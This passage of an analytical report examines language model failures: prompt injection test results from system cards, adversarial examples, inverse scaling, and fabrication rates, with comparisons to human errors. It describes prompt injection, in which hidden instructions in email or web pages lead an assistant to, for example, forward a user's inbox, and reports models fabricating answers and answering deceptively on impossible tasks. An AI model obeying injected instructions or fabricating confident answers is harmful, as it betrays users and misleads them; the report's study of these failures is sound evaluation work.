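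Longer reasoning might help partly because it gives the model a chance to notice a mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), researchers inserted wrong reasoning into models' chains of thought on mathematics problems. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored between 0.987 and 0.994 out of 1 for robustness wherever the wrong reasoning appeared. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 0.917 when the error appeared early and 0.980 when it appeared later. Both models usually recovered, but an error in the chain of thought is a different problem from a misleading question.

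### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

An extra sentence can mislead a reasoning model even when it contains no instruction. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, 2025) looked for sentences that would cause errors when added to any mathematics problem. They settled on three: general advice about money, unrelated trivia, and a question suggesting a wrong answer.

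The researchers found the adversarial sentences using DeepSeek-V3, which is weaker than a reasoning model and cheaper to run. Altered problems misled V3 in 574 of 1,618 cases, and 114 of those also misled the reasoning model R1. When the researchers read through the successful cases, they found that only 60 percent of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals. The rest don't show that a model was fooled, because changing a problem's meaning can change its correct answer.

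In a cleaner main test, Rajeev and colleagues added the three chosen sentences to 225 problems and ran each version several times. They report that R1 made errors on 4.5 percent of problems with the sentences and 1.5 percent without them. For a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, the error rate with the sentences was 8.0 percent, about 2.8 times its rate without them.

This threefold increase probably overstates the effect of any one sentence. A problem counted as an error if any of the three sentences misled the model, so the model had three chances to go wrong. If R1 makes an error in 1.5 percent of single runs, and the errors are independent, three runs with no added text would produce at least one error in

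1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4 percent

of problems. The separate results are a better guide. The advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the suggested answer multiplied it by 2.0, while the trivia had no effect (1.0). The summary of the paper says that trivia about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but for the smaller model the multiplier was only 1.24.

The suggested answer is also the least inhuman of the three, because people tend to anchor too. The experiment is decent evidence that irrelevant text could still disturb a reasoning model in early 2025, but its support for the claim that this happened often is rather weak.

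The sentences also affected how much the models wrote. Responses were more than twice as long as the originals in 16.2 percent of cases for R1, 9.9 percent for o1 and 6.0 percent for o3-mini. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. The rest would be a failure that has faded only in accuracy, since the model gets the right answer but spends more effort on it. (Whether the longer reasoning itself adds to the distraction is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

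### Developers' figures from 2026

Developers now worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads while doing a task. A model summarizing someone's email might obey a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. A competent human assistant would not follow such an instruction from a stranger's letter.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a test with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Anthropic selected the attacks from a larger collection because they worked against many models. The security company Gray Swan, the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers helped build the test. All the models tested had extended reasoning on.

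| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the public versions of its competitors' models, which may include safeguards. So the comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, though there is reason for some suspicion because Anthropic chose the attacks used to test its own product.

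A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier over time, because developers learn what is in it. Anthropic therefore ran other tests with attacks that had improved through repeated attempts on models. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In the browser test, it had ten attempts at each of 129. These are the results without additional safeguards:

| Model | Reasoning | Successful attempts, coding | Scenarios broken, coding (of 40) | Successful attempts, browser | Scenarios broken, browser (of 129) |
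|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | on | 7.03% | 23 | 31.5% | 81 |
| Opus 4.8 | off | 17.44% | 38 | 17.8% | 60 |
| Mythos 5 | on | 0.45% | 8 | 29.7% | 71 |
| Sonnet 5 | on | 0.31% | 7 | 0.93% | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | off | 0.29% | 6 | 1.01% | 7 |
| Opus 5 | on | 0.56% | 13 | 3.70% | 11 |
| Opus 5 | off | 0.41% | 8 | 4.30% | 15 |

Neither capability nor reasoning explains these results well. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, but browser attacks on it succeeded about thirty times as often. Reasoning made Opus 4.8 safer when coding but less safe in the browser, and made little difference to Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Something else changed between these models. The obvious candidate is training against this kind of attack, but the robustness results don't include what training each model had.

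The success rate also depends heavily on the attacker. VentureBeat reports that in February's tests of Opus 4.6, no attack in a restricted coding environment worked in 200 attempts. The later Opus 4.8 failed in more than half of the July coding scenarios. The attacks or the scenarios had probably become harder, since the newer model is unlikely to have been so much worse. If so, February's zero was partly the result of easier tests. The July figures for Opus 5 may also understate its vulnerability, because the coding attacker had practised on earlier models and not on Opus 5.

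### Why a low rate is not resistance

Success rates below 1 percent sound like safety. But an attacker can usually try again, and the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, if each succeeds with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To keep that probability at 1 percent, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01 percent.

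Some scenarios are easier to attack than others, so attempts aren't independent. In the coding test, 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning on succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 13, so the successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios. The average success rate per attempt therefore overstates the danger in most scenarios and understates it in a few.

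Attacks still succeed far more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model worked 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, the success rate rose from 17.8 percent with one attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th. Anthropic replies that its tests deliberately favor the attacker, since real attackers seldom know the exact setting they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. This argument is fair for an attack on one company's system, but less so for an attack placed on a web page that thousands of people's assistants will read.

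Anthropic's strongest protection adds software that checks what the model reads and what it is about to do. With this software on, no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of those a user might meet, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The result is also for the whole product, including the software around the model. The model alone failed in 11 scenarios with reasoning on, so the software works around the model's weakness without removing it.

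### Features that people do not use

One explanation of why the weakness remains comes from image recognition, where researchers have studied it for longer. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this happens because classifiers rely on faint patterns that do help to predict the label but that people don't use. A small change to the picture can disrupt these patterns, which the paper calls non-robust features.

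Researchers altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly so that a classifier took it for a cat, then labeled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set and trained a new network on only the altered pictures. Although the labels all look wrong to a person, the new network did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained information that is true of real cats.

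*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the debate, also reports that when Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training pictures, networks trained on the altered pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary ones. Other research groups, some initially sceptical, replicated and extended the results.

This is a computation view of adversarial inputs. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, whether or not they rely on features that people notice. If fragile features improve predictions, a better-trained network is likely to use them, and its accuracy then depends partly on the same features that make it vulnerable. This also explains why one attack often works on several models, since models trained on similar data would have learned the same features.

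Not every adversarial input fits this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes inputs that exploit predictive features from those that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Retraining might remove such a blind spot without reducing accuracy. Applying either idea to language models is an extrapolation. Some of the sentences that misled V3 also misled R1. Shared features would explain this, but the two have the same base model, so they could also share its blind spots.

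### Go programs that stayed beatable

Go gives a second reason to suspect a deep cause. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any person. Their programs didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97 percent of games by leading KataGo into blunders. Human experts could learn the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack still had the weakness.

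Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but every defence failed against a new opponent trained to beat the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one.

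It should be easy to build a robust Go program, because the rules are fixed and the program trains against an opponent. The failures of Go programs are strong evidence that a program can be very skilled on average and still make errors a club player would avoid. They are weaker evidence about next-token prediction, because Go programs learn by playing to win and still show the same kind of failure as language models. If there is a common cause, it must be broader, such as how neural networks generalize from the cases they have seen.

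### The failure with the most effort behind it

The failure of models on adversarial inputs is hard to explain on the neglect view, because developers have long worked on it. If lack of attention were the only obstacle, this failure should have been among the first to be fixed. Zaremba and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, who said in 2024 that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities and reports its results with each major model.

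Recent results make Carlini's verdict look too pessimistic, though. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of browser attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5 to 3.7 percent with reasoning on, and the share in the coding test fell by more than 90 percent. Howe and colleagues' classifiers improved just as sharply after a few rounds of training. A limit that came purely from the architecture should be harder to overcome. Karpathy could fairly reply that a developer's effort helps only when it goes into training on the right examples, and that much of the earlier effort did not.

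But neglect doesn't explain why defensive training works less well the more an attack differs from those used in training, as it did for both Howe and colleagues' classifiers and Go programs. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones. More defensive training leaves fewer weaknesses, but determined attackers have so far kept finding some of those that remain.

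That search by attackers is also the reason not to generalize from this failure to the others. Ordinary users don't search for words whose letters a model will miscount, so making letter counting 99.9 percent reliable would solve the problem for nearly all of them. If a model resisted 99.9 percent of attacks, about one in ten attackers who could make 100 independent attempts would still succeed.

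## Failures that grow with model size or with longer reasoning

Some errors become more common as models improve at other things. Researchers call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as a model gets larger or its chain of thought gets longer. A larger model may have a stronger learned habit to overcome. A longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Training may also reward a confident guess more than admitting ignorance.

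### A prize for tasks that get worse

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest they ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to submit at least 300 questions with answers and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organizers then ran the questions on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case an entrant had picked questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. They also paid people to answer a sample from each winning task, who agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98 percent of the time. This check matters because a set of true-or-false questions with the labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling.

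The contest drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won a third prize. Nobody won the larger prizes, mainly because the tasks didn't convincingly show that the failures would cause real-world harm. Since the entrants were searching for inverse scaling, the winning tasks show that it exists but not how common it is.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- Memorized text overrides the prompt. Told to redefine π as 462 and give its first digit, a larger model is more likely to answer 3.
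- The model imitates mistakes that are common in its training text, such as rejecting a valid argument that people also tend to get wrong.
- The question resembles an easier one. Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, a model answers "dog".
- The worked examples in the prompt are correct but share an accidental pattern. For example, every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses, and then the model has to judge a bad bet that happened to win.

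The winning task Memo Trap illustrates the first cause. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model is correct if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so guessing would be right half the time. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models grew. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

The small models followed the instruction poorly. The smallest in Google's PaLM family scored 54.6 percent, hardly better than guessing. It had probably not learned the proverbs well enough for them to interfere with following the instruction.

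### Falling curves that turn upward

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the 11 tasks to PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. One improved steadily with size, and on the other six accuracy fell and then rose again:

| Task | 1 billion parameters (% correct) | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
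|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the ending of a famous phrase | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Repeat a sentence without correcting it | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Answer a question containing "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Accept a valid argument | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Round to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |

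Extrapolating from the two smaller models would have given the wrong direction for most of these tasks. But the recovery is often partial, and the largest model beat the smallest only on the last two tasks. The 100 percent in the fourth row is misleading because the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a model that always says "yes" gets a perfect score.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the easier one, so they score below chance. The largest models can ignore the distractor and do the intended task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and didn't test it.

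The Bayesian argument from *Embers of Autoregression* leads to a similar curve. How strongly a model favors "fonder" depends on how much more probable that ending is in ordinary text and on how strongly the model takes the instruction to count against it. Both can grow with size, at different speeds. With invented numbers:

| Model | Odds for "fonder" from ordinary text | Weight of the instruction against it | Result |
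|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Even |
| Medium | 100 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 for "fonder" |
| Large | 200 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 5 to 1 for "heavy" |

The computation view can explain both why a failure grows as a habit gets stronger and why models later recover. But it doesn't predict when the recovery begins, so it is a poor guide to how the next model will behave.

Writing out steps helped on Memo Trap as well. Adding a solved example to the prompt raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 40.2 to 65.9 percent, and an example that included the reasoning raised it to 82.5 percent. The detour view predicts the second gain, but the example alone provided more than half of the total improvement.

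A failure that grows with model size can also shrink later. In another winning task, the model had to copy or capitalize sentences, some of which contained commands. Small models couldn't do it, somewhat larger ones could, and the largest began to follow the commands. McKenzie and colleagues thought prompt injection was likely to keep getting worse with size, but developers have since trained models against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5 percent over 15 attempts for Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

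Inverse scaling with size still turns up in new tests. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares larger and smaller models from four families that can process images. On 13 kinds of question, including jigsaws and locating objects, it finds inverse scaling in at least three of the four families. Some larger models will do worse by chance if enough models are compared on enough kinds of question. But chance is a less convincing explanation for the results on questions that combine several views of a scene, where inverse scaling appeared in all four families.

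### Longer reasoning about two pieces of fruit

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build questions that models answer less accurately the longer they reason. (Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering.) In a typical question, you have an apple and an orange, and the model must work out how many fruits you have. The question also includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code, but the answer is always two.

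Two tests varied the length of the reasoning. In the controlled test, the model was told how much to reason, from none to as many as 16,000 tokens for some models. In the natural test, the model decided for itself, and the shortest of its five answers to each question was compared with the longest.

In the controlled test, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but with reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with the probability statements and about 80 percent with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady with the statements and rose with the code as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy changed little in the controlled test, but in the natural test with five irrelevant statements, it fell from 70 percent for the model's shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest.

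R1's fall is the most striking of these results, but the controlled test is better evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because the researchers chose the length. When a model chooses its own length, a long answer may result from confusion that began early. Even in the controlled test, telling a model to think harder may also suggest that the question is difficult. On the test's evidence, long reasoning does cause errors in Claude Opus 4, but the effect is much smaller than 40 points.

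In its written reasoning, Claude often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details and tried to use them all, which suggests why it failed. This failure differs from the collapse on long puzzles, where the solution itself gets longer and a small mistake can make it wrong.

Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question describes a room of people in which there is a 50.7 percent chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse with longer reasoning, and both often began by naming the paradox. With o3, adding irrelevant statements improved accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize. So although longer reasoning can help a model overcome a learned habit, it can also strengthen the habit.

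On two other tasks, the results depended on the set-up:

- Models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best guide, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the models examples of real students largely corrected this.
- In logic puzzles about who lives where, accuracy fell with length in the natural test, but the controlled results were mixed. The largest puzzles need about 6,400 tokens of deduction at best, well within the limit, so the models had enough room. Their longest answers often contained repeated guesses and second thoughts about correct deductions.

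Models' performance hardly worsened with longer reasoning on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks or on ordinary arithmetic problems, including a set with irrelevant sentences added. Failures that grow with model size therefore seem to be different from failures that grow with longer reasoning, and a model may overcome one kind without the other.

These results apply to one long chain of thought. A model can also spend the extra computation on several separate chains and take the majority answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that treating such methods as interchangeable makes studies hard to compare. Voting can also produce inverse scaling. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, a majority of five chains is right 84 percent of the time if a single chain is right 70 percent of the time, but only 32 percent of the time if a single chain is right 40 percent of the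 time.

Most of the evidence on 2026 models comes from tests that switch reasoning on and off rather than make it longer. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at palindromes in one set-up and Claude Opus 4.8 easier to attack in the browser, but it made little difference to Opus 5. Reasoning can evidently still do harm, but the direction of its effect varies between models.

Whether longer reasoning helps or hurts may depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, before reinforcement learning, a model that answers questions about sound got much worse as its reasoning grew longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the results erratic. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, longer reasoning helped, but only up to about 35 to 40 tokens, where accuracy peaked at 77.1 percent.

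These errors fit the detour view poorly. Claude Opus 4 almost always answered the fruit question correctly when it responded immediately, but it made mistakes when it reasoned first. The view can still accommodate this, since every written token requires another pass that can go wrong, but that would mean a chain of thought replaces one risk with another.

### Fabricated answers from o1 to GPT-6

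The best-documented case of an error that grew and then shrank is fabrication, in which a model produces a false statement instead of "I don't know." In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 correctly answered 59 percent of PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 47 percent for the older o1. But o3 fabricated at a rate of 33 percent, compared with 16 percent for o1. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and that more research was needed to explain the results.

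PersonQA is an internal test, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could find no further details about it. If its rates are shares of all questions, o1 left 37 percent unanswered and o3 only 8 percent. Compared with o1, o3's share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers 17 points higher. Counting only correct answers would put o3 well ahead, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give o1 a score of 31 and o3 a score of 26.

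The same arithmetic explains why training might teach a model to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and admitting ignorance earns 0. A model that is right with probability p gains from guessing when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty (c = 0), guessing raises the expected score however small the chance of being right. With c = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with c = 3, only above 75 percent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also criticizes scoreboards that rank models by accuracy. Reasoning training that rewards only correct final answers sets c to zero, which may be why o3 guessed more, though OpenAI hasn't shown that this was the cause.

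OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that reducing fabrication was a focus of the new models' training. On prompts representing real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, gpt-5-thinking made false claims 65 percent less often than o3. On requests for detailed facts and biographies, also with browsing, OpenAI reports error rates of 0.7 to 1.0 percent for gpt-5-thinking and 4.5 to 5.7 percent for o3. These results can't be combined with PersonQA results to show a trend, because they measure the share of false claims in long answers and the card's section on fabrication doesn't report PersonQA.

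SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, appears in both cards. The last two columns below follow from the published rates:

| Model | Card | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of those not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
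| o4-mini | August 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

The two rows for o3 differ by five points, almost as much as the gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking in August. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest version of an older model each time. The large model therefore improved only modestly on this test. The small model changed much more because it declined to answer more often, and its accuracy was slightly lower than its predecessor's.

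OpenAI also gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Some of these tasks had broken tools or lacked an image the user had asked about. When OpenAI tested the model on questions about charts with the images removed, it answered deceptively 9 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for o3. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that a model should decline, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. The large gain was on questions similar to the training tasks, as with defensive training against attacks.

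This is the best case so far for the neglect view, though in a slightly different form. Developers had paid attention to factual questions, but the usual scoring did not favor leaving one unanswered. After OpenAI rewarded models for abstaining, the error became less common, even though next-token prediction had not changed. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had announced the training before it chose which tests to report.

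The decline since then has been uneven. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, reports that 1.1 percent of claims were incorrect for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2. According to the newsletter karozieminski, GPT-5.5's individual claims were right about 23 percent more often than GPT-5.4's, but its answers were only 3 percent less likely to contain an error, because they contained more facts. For example, if an answer makes ten claims and each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the answer has an 18.3 percent chance of containing an error. With thirteen claims at 1.5 percent each, that chance is still 17.8 percent.

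TokenFeed, a minor news site, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 57 percent on another knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy of any model, and had a fabrication rate of 86 percent. That rate counts only cases where the model didn't know the answer, so it can't be compared directly with o3's 33 percent on PersonQA. Calculated the same way, o3's rate would be about 80 percent. The two tests also ask different questions, so the gap between 80 and 86 percent doesn't show that fabrication has increased.

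OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. The test uses conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. Because OpenAI chose the conversations for those errors, a new model could do better on them even if it made as many errors as earlier models in other conversations.

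## Whether people make the same errors

People also miscount, misread and jump to conclusions. The errors described so far look inhuman partly because we compare models with an imagined person who is rested, attentive and free to check their answers. An error is evidence of an inhuman computation only if people don't make it when they take a fair version of the same test.

### What a fair comparison requires

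Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguistic distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form and has made a performance error, while one who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the competence.

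Psychologists who compare different minds try to remove obstacles that could hide competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor motor control may explain the dropping. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words but never the grammar. Because Nim still fell short of humans on this fairer test, the researchers had better grounds for thinking the difference was deep.

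Firestone, who writes mainly about image recognition, recommends comparing people and machines by giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a different task that tests the same ability. With language models, the limits that matter most are time, instructions and what the person and the model can each perceive.

Equal time is hard to arrange, because people take seconds and models produce tokens. *MentisOculi* (2026) gets around this on a set of visual puzzles by counting only the correct answers that people gave within a certain time. By this measure, Gemini 3 did about as well as people with five to ten seconds. Without a cutoff, people solved more than 60 percent of the hardest puzzles. (The researchers applied the cutoffs afterwards, and people who knew they had five seconds might have worked differently.)

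The same instruction can also restrict a model more than a person. "Reply with the year only" stops a model from writing Mary Shelley's name before giving her birth year, but a person can think of the name silently before replying. So when a model fails at latent composition and a person answers the same question correctly under the same instruction, the person had an advantage.

Human scores need as much scrutiny as model scores. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

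A fair test may show that a difference between people and models is one of circumstance, degree or kind. A difference of circumstance disappears when both work under the same conditions. In a difference of degree, both make the error but at different rates. In a difference of kind, only one makes the error, or both make it for unrelated reasons.

### Readers who miss the t in "the"

Skilled readers overlook letters too. In a letter-detection test, people read a passage for meaning while marking every instance of a given letter, such as t. They miss more t's in "the" than in "rather", a result that Greenberg, Koriat and Vellutino (1998) trace to the psychologist Alice Healy's 1976 work. Healy proposes that readers take in a very familiar word as a unit, without fully identifying its letters. Her later review, *Letter detection* (Healy, 1994), adds that the word's position in the reader's field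 of view and the letter's sound also matter.

A unit that hides its letters seems much like a token, and the resemblance extends to misspelling. Earlier experiments that Koriat and Greenberg (1991) review found that misspelling reduces or removes the disadvantage of common words. Misspelling a word also tends to break it into smaller tokens, whose letters a model has less trouble recalling.

Other evidence weakens the parallel. Hebrew writes some grammatical words as single letters at the start of the next word. Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid (1991) found that readers tended to miss those letters, even though the combined words were no more common than the comparison words. They conclude that readers use such words to work out a sentence's structure, then lose track of them as they move on to its meaning. Greenberg and Koriat (1991) also point out that readers look at short common words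 less often and more briefly. A tokenizer splits text without regard to grammar and doesn't skip any of it.

When people look straight at the word, the disadvantage can reverse. In *Identification of letters in the predesignated target paradigm*, Peterzell, Sinclair and colleagues (1990) had sixteen people fix their eyes on the spot where a letter would appear and then name it. People identified a letter better when it was part of "the", which is called a word superiority effect. People who read in chunks can therefore still see the letters. A reader who is told about a missed t can find it on the page, whereas a model has no letters to check until it spells out the word.

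People and models also have trouble with different words. Readers miss letters in the shortest and most common words, while the models that Larni and colleagues tested almost always gave the correct length of single-token English words but struggled with words of many tokens. People miss letters because they are attending to something else, whereas models make errors because they have to recall the spelling of words that were never spelled out for them.

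### Pairs of words and the alphabet

The alphabet is a practised sequence in which each letter prompts the next, so although nearly everyone finds it hard to recite backwards, this may not be a human reversal curse. To say what comes before Q, many people start at L or M and recite forward until they reach it. A reasoning model does something similar when it finds an obscure woman's son by going through men and recalling each one's mother.

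In experiments by Michael Kahana and other psychologists, people who have studied pairs of words can generally recall either word from the other about equally well. A fact is more like such a pair than a sequence, but GPT-3 could almost never reverse the invented facts it had been trained on.

That comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-3. Volunteers see both words together and know that a memory test is coming, so they can rehearse the pair in both directions. GPT-3 also reversed facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt. In a closer comparison, people would come across Berglund and colleagues' invented sentences during other reading, always in one order, and answer unexpected questions about them a week later. They would forget most of the names, so the test should measure whether they pick the right name from a list more often than chance. In GPT-3, the right name was no more probable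 than a random one.

With logical rules, people tend to err in the opposite direction. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you should turn over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3, as though the rule also said that every 3 has a D behind it. They did so even after Wason had explained that it doesn't, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) recount in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. (Some people may simply pick the cards that the rule mentions.)

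People and models therefore make the same kind of error on practised sequences, though perhaps not to the same degree. They seem to differ in kind on single facts, but the evidence about people comes from an easier task than the one the models failed.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

People often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. An example is the argument that all bakers own ovens and some people who own ovens get up early, so some bakers get up early. It sounds fine but is invalid, because the oven owners who get up early might all be non-bakers. Replacing "get up early" with "have never baked anything" keeps the same form but makes the flaw obvious. In an older experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time.

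Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind, so that the models couldn't have seen them, and gave them to people and to models including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. The same problems tended to be hard for both, and models were more confident on problems that people answered quickly. On very simple inferences, both were nearly always right, and whether the answer was believable made little difference.

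People did worse than the larger models on the card task, and overall they did no better than chance. The slowest 15 percent of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on it, beat chance when the rule described a realistic situation, but not when it was arbitrary. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a study in which even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the arbitrary versions. A chain of thought helped strong models with the arbitrary versions.

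The models might have copied this bias from human writing. Or models and people might both have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which is a sensible assumption in daily life. Either way, the bias isn't an inhuman failure, because people share it. Models and people differ only in how strongly they show it, and on the card task the models do better.

This verdict probably doesn't extend to the ciphers. A person who shifts letters by twelve places with a pencil follows the same steps whether or not the message is likely, although someone in a hurry might well read "lime" as "time". Lampinen and colleagues tested arguments, where people use their beliefs to judge a conclusion, rather than procedures that a person can carry out mechanically.

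### Ten thousand people at the car wash

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) gives a human baseline for the car wash question. Wunderlich wrote it for Opper, a company that sells access to models, and another company, Rapidata, collected the human answers. Of 10,000 people, 71.5 percent said to drive, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. GPT-5 chose to drive at about the same rate, in seven of ten attempts, while 33 of the 53 models never did.

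The conditions favored the models in one respect, because they had to fill in a field for their reasoning while people just pressed one of two buttons. Rapidata typically puts such questions to people inside mobile apps, in place of an advertisement, so they had little reason to be careful. Suppose a share g of them pressed a button at random and the rest were right with probability a. The expected share of correct answers is

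(1 − g)a + g/2.

If everyone who read the question got it right (a = 1), then 57 percent of people must have answered at random for the overall share of correct answers to be 71.5 percent. That seems too many, so some people probably read the question and still said to walk.

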